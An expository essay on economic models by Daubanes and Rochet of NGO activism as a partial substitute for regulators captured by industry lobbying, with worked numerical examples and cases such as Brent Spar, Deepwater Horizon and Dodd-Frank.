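# NGO activism as a substitute for regulators captured by industry

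## Why activists might do a regulator's job

Governments appoint agencies to stop companies from harming the public, but companies have good reasons to win those agencies over. When they succeed, activist groups sometimes take up part of the agency's work by putting pressure on the companies themselves. In a series of papers from 2013 to 2019, the economists Julien Daubanes and Jean-Charles Rochet conclude that whether society gains from this depends on how cheaply an industry can buy influence, how much the activists know, and what a campaign costs.

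### Harm to outsiders

A dry cleaner on the ground floor of a block of flats may leak solvent vapour into the flat above. The owner makes money and the customers get clean suits, but the family upstairs gets nothing in return for breathing the vapour. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the deal. The owner has no reason to count it and will run the machines as long as the shop makes a profit.

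The family could sue, but they would have to hire a lawyer, prove that this vapour caused these headaches, and wait. *Activists versus Captured Regulators* (Daubanes and Rochet, 2013) quotes the economist Andrei Shleifer's view that courts resolve such disputes in ways that are "costly, unpredictable, and ineffective". So most societies also appoint regulators, officials who know what the solvent does, own the instruments to measure it, and have the legal right to inspect the shop. Lawmakers cannot visit every shop, so they write a general rule and leave individual cases to the officials, because they can find out things that nobody else can.

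To compare a world with regulators, or activists, with a world without them, one needs a measure of how well society is doing. Daubanes and Rochet use social welfare, which in their work has a precise and rather austere meaning:

social welfare = the industry's profit − the harm to everyone else − what companies spend on lobbying − what activists spend on campaigning

Suppose that the dry cleaner earns 100 a week and the vapour does harm worth 150, net of any benefit to outsiders. Welfare is −50 if the shop runs and zero if an inspector closes it. If the owner spends 20 on persuading the inspector to look away, and the shop stays open, welfare falls to −70. If the neighbours then spend 10 on a campaign that closes the shop, welfare is −30, which is better than −70 but worse than the zero that an honest inspector would have achieved.

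This measure gives a pound of profit the same weight as a pound of harm, no matter who gains or suffers. If the vapour had done only 60 of harm, the shop would count as good for society and a campaign to close it as a mistake, even though nobody compensates the family upstairs. Readers who think a victim's loss should weigh more than an owner's gain will find more campaigns justified than the economists do. The measure also treats lobbying as pure waste. Some economists see lobbyists as advocates who bring officials useful information. Daubanes and Rochet (2016), in *The Rise of NGO Activism*, reply that this fits courts and lawmakers better than regulators, whom governments choose for their expertise.

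### NGOs and private politics

NGO stands for non-governmental organisation, a term that in everyday speech also covers charities that dig wells or run clinics. In the economics of activism, it means a not-for-profit organisation, independent of government and business, that opposes company conduct it considers harmful. Consumer associations and environmental groups are the usual examples. Daubanes and Rochet leave out trade unions because a union seeks gains for its own members. Covalence, a firm that keeps a database on corporate reputations, counted 831 NGOs that made more than 18,000 criticisms of companies worldwide between 2002 and 2014.

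An NGO that wants a company to change can use public politics, which works through lawmakers, agencies, courts or elections, or private politics, which means pressing the company directly without using the state. The second term comes from David Baron, an economist at Stanford's business school. Baron (2001), in *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy*, set out a theory of an activist who tries to change how a firm produces things to benefit people whose interests the activist supports. Such an activist cannot fine anyone or revoke a licence, and has a hold over the firm only because the public might take the activist's side. Baron (2003), in *Private Politics*, explained that the conflict is private because neither side relies on legislation or the courts, and political because each side is trying to impose its will.

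In the summer of 2000, before the Sydney Olympics, Greenpeace wanted Coca-Cola, a sponsor of the Games, to stop cooling its drinks machines with hydrofluorocarbons, gases that warm the climate. Greenpeace could have lobbied the Australian government or the US Congress to ban the gases, or asked environmental agencies for new rules. *Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003) describes how it instead launched a boycott and produced a poster of the company's polar bears on a melting ice cap, for people to print out and paste onto the machines. Coca-Cola then promised, without any change in the law, to stop using the gases in refrigeration by the 2004 Athens Games.

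The two routes sometimes overlap. An NGO that sues a company is using the courts, which are part of the state, but it may care more about the bad publicity for the company than about the verdict. Daubanes and Rochet acknowledge this overlap and count lawsuits among campaign tactics.

Coca-Cola was self-regulating, which means restricting its own conduct without being legally required to. Daubanes and Rochet give other examples. After NGOs intervened, Nike tightened its social standards in the early 1990s and Citigroup its environmental standards in 2004. In 2013 Starbucks offered to pay taxes that it did not legally owe. In 2015 Dunkin' Donuts gave up a potentially toxic nanoparticle ingredient that the US Food and Drug Administration allowed. Outsiders often find it hard to tell why a company regulates itself. Baron distinguished three motives that can produce the same behaviour: profit,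 altruism and the activist's threat. A company that gives in to a threat has every reason to describe the decision as altruism. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz argue in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* that firms also use modest voluntary limits to head off stricter laws. If so, an activist's victory over a company may deprive the public of a better rule.

### Why oppose a project that the regulator approved?

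In the Dunkin' Donuts case, a campaign group with no scientists or legal powers got the company to remove an ingredient that a public agency with both had allowed. This is odd, because if regulators are well informed and weigh harms against benefits, the projects they approve should do more good than harm, and campaigns against those projects should only do damage.

The best-known case of activists overriding a regulator is the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage platform of about 14,500 tons that Shell's British arm wanted to sink at sea in the mid-1990s. The British Department of Trade and Industry approved the plan, relying on Shell's estimate that about 50 tonnes of oil remained on board, which several outside studies supported. Greenpeace put the figure at 5,500 tonnes. Its activists landed on the platform in April 1995 with nine journalists and stayed for three weeks, and a boycott followed.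 Baron reports that sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by 20 to 30 percent, and by 40 percent in some areas. In June Shell gave in and agreed to dismantle the platform on land. Later audits found 75 to 100 tonnes of oil. Greenpeace had taken its samples badly, during an illegal occupation, and Daubanes and Rochet judge that the boycott pushed Shell into the worse option.

Activists might campaign against a project that a regulator has approved, and society might tolerate this, because the approval can be unreliable. Daubanes and Rochet's explanation is regulatory capture, in which an industry's own efforts bend the regulator's decisions away from the public interest. If an inspector has become friends with the dry cleaner, for example, an approval tells the neighbours very little about whether the vapour is safe. Daubanes and Rochet point to the agencies in charge before three disasters: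 the banking supervisors before the financial crisis of 2008, the US office that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, and Japan's nuclear safety agency before the Fukushima accident of 2011. In each case, they write, the aftermath revealed capture or industry influence. These cases can't show how common capture is, because inquiries are held after disasters and not where none occurred, but they do show that an official approval can be less reliable than it looks.

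Activists who distrust an agency would struggle to win it back by outlobbying the industry, because companies spend far more on lobbying. By Daubanes and Rochet's count, NGOs based in the United States spent $2.3 billion on lobbying between 2002 and 2014, while US companies spent over $36 billion, nearly sixteen times as much (both in 2014 dollars). The health and finance industries each spent around $5.5 billion, more than twice the NGOs' total.

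Daubanes and Rochet took the figures from the Center for Responsive Politics, a research group that compiles the lobbying reports required by US law. For the NGO side, they added up all lobbying spending by non-profits and all lobbying spending on a handful of issues where NGOs tend to oppose industry, such as human rights, the environment and gun control. Many non-profits never campaign against a company, so the true gap is probably wider. But lobbying spending is a poor measure of influence. NGOs can also sway voters, and Daubanes and Rochet mention governments that banned fracking, the extraction of gas by injecting fluid into rock, after activists had turned public opinion against it. The totals show that activists cannot match companies' lobbying spending, but not how much that spending affects policy.

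Activists had noticed the imbalance. In June 2001 the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman wrote about an international boycott of Exxon Mobil and quoted Paul Gilding, a former head of Greenpeace, on the new approach: "you want to play markets – let's play." The column also says that lobbying governments takes forever and can "easily be counter-lobbied by corporations". Daubanes and Rochet credit that line to Gilding too, while Baron, citing the same column, attributes it to Friedman. A company can outspend an NGO on lobbying, but it cannot so easily stop motorists from buying petrol elsewhere. By 2007 Baron and Diermeier's *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* described a general shift of activist NGOs from public to private politics. Daubanes and Rochet add that the internet made it cheaper to oppose firms directly, which would have encouraged this shift even if lobbying had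 remained as effective as before.

### Courts, regulators, activists

The idea that one institution steps in when industry overwhelms another is older than the work on NGOs. In 1952 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith described "countervailing power", the tendency of strong firms to give rise to strong opponents. In 2003 Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer asked why the United States came to rely on regulators, around the start of the twentieth century, for disputes that people had earlier taken to court. As Daubanes and Rochet summarise it, their explanation is that industry had more at stake by then, and regulators were harder to subvert than private litigation.

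Daubanes and Rochet argue that companies and their projects kept growing through the second half of the century, which raised the gains from swaying a regulator until regulators too were vulnerable. In their account, activists then took over some of the regulators' work. Public opinion in the United States fits this account. In a 2015 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 65 percent of people there said that they trusted NGOs and 41 percent that they trusted the federal government. Trust is weak evidence, though, because people can distrust a government for many reasons unrelated to capture.

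Daubanes and Rochet's argument changed between 2013 and 2019. In 2013 they took the regulator's sympathy for the industry as given and asked what happens when there are stubborn activists, whom no company can buy off. They found that activism can raise social welfare even though activists know less than regulators and their campaigns use up resources, because a regulator who expects a boycott has a reason to decide better from the start. In the 2016 version, which they also circulated that year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as *A Theory of NGO Activism*, the industry pays for the regulator's sympathy, which lets them ask whether the threat of activism makes lobbying unprofitable. *The Rise of NGO Activism* (Daubanes and Rochet, 2019), published in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, cautiously suggests that the growth of activism "might be related" to companies'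 influence over regulators.

They also don't think activists could replace regulators altogether. In the 2016 paper, they describe NGO activism as a complement to public regulation and explicitly not a substitute. An activist group can do a regulator's job on a particular project by stopping what the regulator should have stopped, but it has no right to inspect the premises and cannot write rules that bind other companies.

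Most of these cases concern oil, banks and food. AI companies now lobby heavily against laws meant to make AI safe, and activist groups have begun to press the companies directly. Does the lobbying make that pressure more valuable, or is the pressure only a weak substitute for a regulator the industry has not captured?

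## What regulatory capture is and how it can be modelled

Capture is easy to recognise when an inspector befriends the dry cleaner being inspected, because anyone can see whose side the inspector has taken. Most accusations of capture are harder to settle. The accuser usually knows that an agency made a decision, that the industry liked it, and that industry people had been talking to the agency beforehand. But all of this could also be true of an honest agency that happened to agree with the industry.

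### From Stigler to a stricter definition

The modern idea of capture owes most to George Stigler, a Chicago economist who published "The Theory of Economic Regulation" in 1971. Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit, against the view that governments regulate to correct market failures such as the leaking solvent. Among his examples were occupational licences, which keep newcomers out of a trade, so the people already in it can charge more. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Fifty years later, an essay in the online magazine ProMarket used the line about regulation being "acquired by the industry" as its prime example of Stigler's habit of overclaiming.

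In a 1991 article, the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled lawmakers and the regulatory agency as separate actors within government. Lawmakers rely on the agency because it can find out things about a company that they cannot, and the company can reward the agency for keeping quiet about what it finds. If lawmakers knew everything the agency knew, the company would gain nothing from the agency's silence.

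The strictest definition comes from Carpenter and Moss (2014), who write in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that capture happens when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture must define the public interest precisely enough for someone else to prove the definition wrong, and show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. They must also show that the industry wanted this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

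Most people who allege capture lack proof of intent and action. Stigler had taught economists to deduce a rule's true purpose from its effects. But the economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation makes somebody richer, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some. Carpenter and Moss give an older example of loose evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railways. Olney reasoned that the older the commission got, the more it would see things the railways' way. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it proves only that one interested observer expected it. Carpenter and Moss think the best American case is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided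 which airlines could enter the market, but even there they find proof of the industry's role elusive.

Their standard also has a weakness, because it depends on a definition of the public interest. In another ProMarket article, Carpenter suggests defining it by the laws that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This gives researchers a firm benchmark, but an agency that faithfully carries out a law the industry helped to write will look uncaptured.

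Carpenter and Moss also separate degrees of capture. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it entirely. They suspect that weak capture is common. They also point out that Stigler worried about industries that wanted more rules, to keep out competitors, while recent complaints mostly concern industries that want fewer rules or weaker enforcement. They call the latter corrosive capture. A company that wants a harmful project approved with little scrutiny is seeking corrosive capture.

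### Influence that is not capture

An accusation of regulatory capture does not prove much. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, a study of rule-making at the US Food and Drug Administration, found that interest groups were more inclined to call a rule captured when they had not got their way. In such cases the agency may have weighed the evidence differently, as the law allows. Decisions that repeatedly match an industry's requests do not prove much either. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, lists other explanations for such a match, including the possibility that the industry and the public wanted the same thing.

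A regulator may also change course because a company produced good data. This is not capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition, since the decision has moved towards the public interest. In practice, the line is blurred. Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, observes that some scholars condemn close relations between agencies and industry as capture while others recommend them as collaboration, and argues that the difference is one of degree or outcome.

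Officials who have spent years among bankers may come to see the world as bankers do, without anyone persuading them. James Kwak, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, calls this cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss accept the term but hold it to the same standard as other kinds of capture, so it applies only if firms deliberately set out to shape the climate of opinion for their own gain and the public lost by it. Bank supervisors who picked up their faith in markets at university, along with the bankers they supervise, are not captured by this standard, though they may approve the same bad projects as supervisors who are. Activists can therefore have good reason to distrust an approval even when the regulator has not been captured.

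Influence over lawmakers is the hardest case to separate from regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss's definition covers laws as well as their enforcement, so an industry that gets a statute written in its favour can count as having captured regulation, though they think the term fits less well when elected politicians loosen the rules and voters keep re-electing them. Daubanes and Rochet confine their model to agencies and note that lawmakers would need a slightly different one. Yet much of the evidence they cite for industry influence concerns banks that swayed the votes of elected representatives. It shows that money can influence politicians, but extending that conclusion to inspectors requires an assumption.

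### The agency behind Deepwater Horizon

Daubanes and Rochet cite the Minerals Management Service as an example of capture or industry influence. The agency oversaw offshore drilling when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing eleven people. The evidence of capture looks strong. Government investigators had found that staff accepted food, drink and lodging from oil companies, and abused alcohol and drugs at parties the industry hosted. A *Wall Street Journal* columnist called the agency a rubber stamp for BP, whose well had blown out.

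The agency, however, both collected the government's share of oil and gas revenue and regulated safety. Reiss traces the notorious gifts and parties to a programme in which the agency took its royalties as oil or gas, which it then sold. *Captured by Disaster?* (Carrigan, 2014) reinterprets the agency's record. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports an earlier version of the argument, that the misconduct happened largely in the revenue unit, which was separate from the safety offices in both location and function. Carrigan added that Congress would probably have noticed if revenue collection had been corrupting the safety work, and that congressional oversight had concentrated on revenue for years before the spill.

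The last point is weak, because legislators who cared mainly about the money had little reason to look for safety problems. The separation was not complete either, since Carpenter and Moss mention inspectors among those who mixed too freely with oil managers. Still, Carrigan's main point holds up well against their test. The public interest in safe drilling is easy to state, and supervision clearly fell short of it, but there is no proof that the industry's favours caused the shortfall, and most of the known favours went to people who did not regulate safety. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, takes a harsher view of the companies in *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency to Continue Negligent Offshore Drilling* (2017), but even it accuses them only of exploiting a weak regulator, which is capture only if the industry made the regulator weak. On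 this evidence, capture of the safety offices is plausible but unproven, and Daubanes and Rochet's list of disasters supports their case less firmly than it seems to.

### Putting a price on sympathy

Daubanes and Rochet assume that an industry can buy a regulator's sympathy, and they work out when it will choose to do so. They do not try to detect capture.

A single firm, representing its industry, has a project of size q. For each unit of size, the project brings the firm a profit v and does harm c to everyone else. The project is either good, with a harm cL smaller than v, or bad, with a harm cH larger than v. The probability that it is bad is pH. The firm wants to go ahead either way, but it needs permission from a regulator, who can see how harmful the project is.

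In a simple example, a firm earns a profit of 10 from a project of size 1, which has a one-in-five chance of being bad. A good project does harm of 4 and a bad one does harm of 25, so a good project adds 6 to social welfare and a bad one subtracts 15. An honest regulator approves only the good projects, so average welfare is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, the highest possible in this example.

Lobbying changes what the regulator cares about. Daubanes and Rochet assume that the regulator tries to make the following sum as large as possible:

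U + (1 + α)π

Here π is the firm's profit and U is the surplus of the rest of society, which is the harm with a minus sign. The regulator's bias, α, is the extra weight that a captured regulator gives to profit. A regulator with α = 0 weighs profit and harm equally, while one with α = 0.5 counts each pound of profit as £1.50 and each pound of harm as £1.

Faced with the bad project, the regulator compares a harm of 25 with a profit of 10 that the bias has inflated. Approval comes once (1 + α) × 10 reaches 25, which means a bias of 1.5. The general rule is that a regulator approves a bad project when

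α ≥ (cH − v)/v

A bias below 1.5 doesn't change any decision. A regulator with a bias of 1.4, for example, favours the industry but still rejects every bad project. If a firm lobbies at all, it will therefore lobby just enough to produce a bias of exactly 1.5.

To find out what that costs, Daubanes and Rochet suppose that spending e on lobbying produces a bias of α = e/i, where i is the price of one unit of bias. If i is 0.8, the firm must spend 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. It spends the money before anyone knows whether the project will turn out good or bad. Since the regulator would approve a good project anyway, the money helps only in the one case in five where the project is bad, and there it saves a profit of 10. On average the lobbying is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. Paying 1.2 for something worth 2 is good business, so the firm lobbies, and it would go on doing so until i rose above about 1.33. In general,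 lobbying pays if

i/q ≤ pH·v²/(cH − v)

The left-hand side is the relative cost of influence, which is the price of bias, i, relative to the size of the project. Size matters because a bias of 1.5 is enough to get a bad project approved whatever its size, while the profit grows with the project. Suppose that i is 2, so that lobbying costs 3. The firm would not lobby for a project of size 1, which would gain it 2, but it would for a project of size 2, which would gain it 4. Daubanes and Rochet think influence became no more expensive in most countries, so growing projects could have made regulators vulnerable.

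With a project of size 1 and i at 0.8, the regulator now approves everything. Bad projects cost society 0.2 × 15 = 3 on average and lobbying costs another 1.2, so welfare drops from 4.8 to 0.6. Without a regulator, the firm would also carry out every project but would spend nothing on lobbying, and welfare would be 1.8. Capture in this model is therefore always strong in Carpenter and Moss's terms. The regulator either does its job perfectly or does nothing except absorb lobbying money. The model leaves out weakly captured agencies, which stop some bad projects and let others through, and which Carpenter and Moss believe to be common. Because even these agencies prevent some harm, the model probably exaggerates what society loses when an industry lobbies successfully.

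The result also depends on what the firm knows. In a later version of the paper, Daubanes and Rochet consider a firm that learns whether its project is bad before it lobbies. If the project is bad, lobbying gives the firm a sure profit of 10 instead of a one-in-five chance of it, so in the example it would lobby as long as i stayed below 6.67, five times the earlier limit. Companies often know a good deal about their own products, and for them lobbying is worthwhile unless influence is very expensive. This does not hold if activists are watching, because lobbying only for bad projects would reveal that the project is bad.

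### Why half-measures can backfire

The obvious remedy would be for governments to make influence more expensive, for example by forbidding gifts or making officials wait before taking jobs in the industry. Daubanes and Rochet regard this as the first response to consider, and in their model it means raising i. The table shows the same firm, with a project of size 1, as i rises.

| Cost of influence (i) | Cost of a bias of 1.5 | Does the firm lobby? | Average welfare |
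|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | Yes | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | Yes | 0.6 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | Yes | 0 |
| 1.4 | 2.1 | No | 4.8 |

Raising i from 0.2 to 0.8 makes the regulator four times as expensive to sway but leaves society worse off. The firm still finds lobbying worthwhile and the regulator still approves every bad project, so the only change is that the firm spends 1.2 on lobbying instead of 0.3. Welfare keeps falling as i rises, until lobbying no longer pays and welfare jumps to 4.8. Just below that value of i, welfare is negative, a case Daubanes and Rochet rule out by assumption because society would then do better to close the industry.

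Daubanes and Rochet think something like this happened to American banking. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis. The act created new agencies, and its supporters hoped it would make capture harder. Daubanes and Rochet cite a 2011 study by Gibson Brandon and Padovani, who found that the stricter regulation led banks to lobby more. They interpret this to mean that the law made influence more expensive, but not expensive enough to stop anyone from buying it.

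The finding fits that reading, but it fits others too. A law that creates new agencies also creates new decisions for banks to lobby about, so their spending could have risen even if officials were as easy to sway as before. The rise in spending also doesn't show that the lobbying worked.

The result that a partial reform wastes money and achieves nothing also depends on the assumption that every bad project is equally bad. Suppose another industry is identical except that its bad projects do harm of 40. Its regulator would need a bias of 3 to approve them. At an i of 0.2 this bias costs 0.6, and the industry buys it. At 0.8 it costs 2.4, more than the 2 it is worth, and the industry stops lobbying. The reform that only raised the lobbying bill in the first industry would therefore restore an honest regulator in this one. Real agencies supervise many kinds of projects, so a reform that doesn't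 end capture may still protect the public from the worst of them.

### Lobbyists who know something

All these calculations treat lobbying as wasted money. In *Regulatory capture and quality* (2016), Laurence Tai similarly models an industry that spends effort to shift a regulator's preferences, but reaches a different conclusion. Some of this effort only wins sympathy, while some produces information that both wins sympathy and improves the regulation, by making the regulator less uncertain about a policy's effects. The chance of capturing the regulator can lead the industry to supply more information, because influence is part of the reward. Tai concludes that making a regulator immune to capture is not, in general, the best policy.

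In the running example, if the regulator knew only the odds of harm, the average harm of a project would be 8.2, less than the profit of 10. Even an honest regulator would then approve everything, and welfare would be 1.8 instead of 4.8. Knowing which projects are bad is therefore worth 3, far more than the 1.2 spent on lobbying when i is 0.8. A regulator with a bias of 1 still rejects all the bad projects, so it would be worth accepting a little bias in exchange for the facts. With a bias of 1.5, the facts would be useless because the regulator would approve the project whatever they were.

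Daubanes and Rochet answer that regulators are already experts. This is true by assumption in their model, where the regulator observes the harm without effort or expense. It also holds well enough for the dry cleaner, whose vapour an inspector can measure. It is less convincing when the company holds the relevant data, because even experts need that data to judge the harm.

Since 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates air safety in the United States, has collected such data by waiving penalties for airlines and staff who report safety problems. Reiss cites an estimate of about 900,000 reports, and the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that they contain information available from no other source. The reports gave the agency facts it could not have gathered through inspections, although its promise not to punish airlines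 could make it look captured to a suspicious observer. Reiss does not claim that the reports caused the long fall in fatal accidents, since much else changed in the same years.

The same agency is also an example of the harm such closeness can do. In 2007 it emerged that Southwest Airlines had been flying many aircraft in breach of a safety directive, some of them with fatigue cracks. An inspector had apparently raised the alarm as early as 2003, but the agency's principal maintenance inspector was on close terms with the airline's senior managers and nothing happened. Agency staff had also warned Southwest of upcoming inspections.

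## How activists can stop a project the regulator approved

In the running example, the firm spends 1.2 on lobbying and gets a regulator who approves everything, including the one project in five that causes harm of 25 and earns a profit of 10. Daubanes and Rochet add activists, who can make the regulator's permission expensive to use but cannot withdraw it.

### The order of play

The firm lobbies before anyone knows whether its project is good or bad. The regulator then finds out and approves or rejects the project. If the regulator rejects it, the activists have nothing to do. If the regulator approves it, they estimate the harm from whatever information they can find and decide whether to mobilise, which means visibly assembling staff, money and allies. The firm sees how strong the mobilisation is and either abandons the project or carries on, in which case the activists launch their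 campaign. The firm then sees how much damage the campaign has done and either concedes or goes ahead.

Daubanes and Rochet illustrate the sequence with the Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group that opposed Citigroup's financing of harmful projects in 2004. The group assigned staff and money to the issue and discussed it publicly before demanding stricter standards. Later it urged the bank's customers to cut up their credit cards and mail the pieces to Citigroup. This two-stage sequence comes from a 2012 model by Baron, who had studied the conflict.

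The strength of the mobilisation, m, sets the maximum damage a campaign can do. The actual damage, h, also depends on things the activists do not control, so Daubanes and Rochet treat it as random, with every value between 0 and m equally likely. If m is 20, the average damage is 10.

A firm that concedes still bears a share ω of the damage, since some of the customers who cut up their cards will never come back. If ω = 0.6 and the damage is 20, a firm that concedes loses 12 and gives up the project, while a firm that goes ahead loses the full 20 but keeps its profit of 10.

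Activists sometimes step in while officials are still deciding, as they did before several American states and European governments banned fracking. Daubanes and Rochet say their model would need a slight change to cover such cases.

### Why the firm gives up at once

The firm's behaviour is easiest to work out from the end of the story. Suppose that ω is 0.6 and a campaign has done damage h. Going ahead leaves the firm with 10 − h, and conceding leaves it with −0.6h. Conceding is better only if it saves at least as much as the project earns, so 0.4h must be at least 10 and the damage at least 25. In general, a firm concedes after a campaign if

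h ≥ vq/(1 − ω)

Now go back to the moment when the firm faces a mobilisation of 20 and no campaign has begun. The damage cannot exceed 20, so the firm knows that it will never reach the 25 that would make it concede. It would go ahead and take the damage, which on average is 10 and cancels the whole profit. Carrying on is therefore worth nothing, and Daubanes and Rochet assume that a firm with nothing to gain drops the project. If the mobilisation were 19, the firm could expect to keep 0.5 and would carry on. The general condition for giving up at once is that vq − m/2 is zero or less, or

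m ≥ 2vq

This reasoning requires that damage of 2vq or less never makes the firm concede. By the condition for conceding, that is true when 2vq ≤ vq/(1 − ω), which means ω is at least ½. Daubanes and Rochet assumed this in April 2016 because companies had come to see their reputations as a major risk. They cite a 2004 report in *The Economist* that called the loss of a good name the biggest risk any company faces, but this is a journalist's judgement and does not measure ω.

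If most of the damage from a campaign lasts whatever the firm does, the firm gains little by conceding afterwards, so it never does. The activists can therefore influence the firm only by threatening a campaign. Mobilising below 20 changes nothing and going above 20 only adds expense, so they mobilise at exactly 20 or not at all. The threat is believable because the campaign itself costs them nothing once they have mobilised. Real groups have to pay for advertisements and lawyers, and a firm might reasonably doubt that they will.

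### What the activists want

In the 2016 versions, the activists try to make this sum as large as possible:

U + (1 − β)π − γm

As before, U is the negative of the harm and π is the firm's profit. The bias β measures how much the activists discount profit, just as α measures how much a captured regulator inflates it. At β = 0 they care about profit as much as society does, and at β = 1 they ignore it. The campaign cost γ is their cost per unit of mobilisation.

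Let β be 0.2 and γ be 0.2. The activists count a profit of 10 as 8, and the mobilisation of 20 that stops a project costs them 4. If they leave the project alone, they value the outcome at 8 minus the harm they expect. If they stop it, they are left with −4. They will therefore mobilise if they expect harm of at least 12. The general threshold is

(1 + 2γ − β)v

If stopping projects cost nothing, society would stop any that did harm above 10. These activists tolerate slightly more harm, because the cost of mobilising raises their threshold by more than their dislike of profit lowers it. With β = 0.4, their threshold would be exactly 10, the same as an honest regulator's. So a group whose opinions seem unreasonable may still choose its targets sensibly if campaigning is expensive enough.

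Daubanes and Rochet rule out two kinds of activist. If γ were 1 and β zero, the threshold would be 30, and the group would not stop a project it knew to be bad. If the threshold were below 8.2, the average harm of a project, the group would oppose everything a captured regulator approved, even without any information. In the July 2016 version they call both groups "extremist", because neither would change its behaviour whatever it learned.

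The formulas changed as the paper developed:

| Version | What the activists aim for | Assumption about ω | Mobilisation that stops a project | Activists' threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | largest U + (1 − β)π − γm | at least 1/2 | 2vq | (1 + 2γ − β)v |
| July 2016 | largest U + (1 − β)π − γm | at least 1/17 | ηvq | (1 + γη − β)v |
| 2019 | smallest harm + γm | at least 1/17 | ηvq | γηv |

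The number η is 2 if ω is at least ½, and rises as ω falls below ½. In the online appendix to the 2019 article, Daubanes and Rochet drop β, which is the same as setting it to 1 in the earlier formulas. Activists in the published article therefore care only about the harm and their own costs, not about profit.

In the running example, where γ = 0.2, the 2019 threshold is 4, and the activists would oppose every project that a captured regulator approved. But the 2019 model applies only if γ is above 0.41. At γ = 0.6 the threshold is 12 again, and activists who ignore profit choose the same targets as activists in the 2016 model for whom mobilising costs a third as much. The calculations below use the April 2016 formulas.

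### How the activists judge an approved project

Activists have no right to inspect the firm, so they get only a rough reading of the harm. Daubanes and Rochet write this signal as

s = c + σε

where c is the true harm per unit of size, ε is random error that is as likely to be too high as too low, and σ, the opacity, measures how large the errors tend to be. In their July 2016 version they explain that opacity depends on how complicated the industry's projects are, how open its regulation is, and how expert the activists are.

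The activists also know that the regulator approved the project, but how much they can infer from this depends on whether the regulator is captured. An honest regulator approves only good projects, so its approval proves that the harm is 4. The activists then stay at home even if their own reading is 40, because they know the reading must be wrong. A captured regulator approves everything, so the activists learn nothing from its approval and have only their own reading and the original one-in-five chance that the project is bad.

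The activists combine the two with Bayes' rule, which weighs each possibility by how likely it was beforehand and how well it fits the new evidence. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and σ is 10. A bad project is more likely than a good one to produce a reading of 17, but good projects are four times as common, so the chance that this one is bad is about 30 percent. The expected harm is then 10.2, which is below the activists' threshold, so they leave the project alone. A reading of 20 raises the chance to 44 percent and the expected harm to 13.3, so they mobilise. They mobilise whenever the reading is above about 18.8.

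The rest of the model depends on two probabilities that follow from this line. ΦH is the chance that the activists stop a bad project that a captured regulator has approved, and ΦL is the chance that they stop a good one. Readings scatter around 25 for bad projects and around 4 for good ones. At σ = 10, 73 percent of the readings for bad projects and 7 percent of those for good projects are above 18.8, so ΦH is 0.73 and ΦL is 0.07.

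As opacity rises, ΦH falls steadily, since activists trust their readings less and demand stronger evidence before acting. ΦL rises at first and then falls, because activists with perfect information never attack a good project by mistake, those with some information sometimes do, and those with no information never attack at all.

It is hard to accept the model's assumption that activists always know whether the regulator is captured, and so never oppose an honest regulator's decision. Greenpeace did not trust the approval of the Brent Spar plan, and Daubanes and Rochet blame the result on poor sampling, without accusing the British department of capture. But in their model, bad samples can't cause a boycott on their own. The model also leaves out groups that wrongly distrust an honest agency, and such groups would make more mistakes than ΦL allows for.

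### How activists make lobbying unprofitable

The firm decides whether to lobby with all this in mind. Without activists, a bias of 1.5 is worth 2 to it. With activists, the approval of a bad project is worth something only if they fail to stop it, which happens with probability 1 − ΦH. By Daubanes and Rochet's reckoning, the firm therefore lobbies only if

(1 − ΦH)·pH·v·q ≥ i(cH − v)/v

The left side is what the firm can now expect to gain, and the right side is the price of the bias it needs, which is 1.2 in the example. The table gives the results for four levels of opacity, again with errors that follow a bell curve.

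| Opacity (σ) | Chance of stopping a bad project (ΦH) | Chance of stopping a good project (ΦL) | Value of lobbying to the firm | Does lobbying at 1.2 pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 1% | 0.06 | No |
| 10 | 73% | 7% | 0.53 | No |
| 20 | 37% | 8% | 1.26 | Yes, just |
| 30 | 17% | 5% | 1.65 | Yes |

When σ is 10, the firm does not lobby, so the regulator stays honest, every approved project is good, and the activists never need to mobilise. The 73 percent is the chance that they would stop a bad project if the regulator approved one. Because of that chance, the firm no longer finds it worth paying to bias the regulator, so the activists keep the agency honest without contacting it.

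Activists have the same effect as a rise in the price of influence. Without them, the firm lobbies if i is at most 1.33. With them, the limit drops to 0.84 at σ = 20 and to 0.36 at σ = 10. Half-hearted reforms only raise the lobbying bill. Activists instead reduce the return on lobbying, while the bill stays at 1.2 as long as the firm lobbies.

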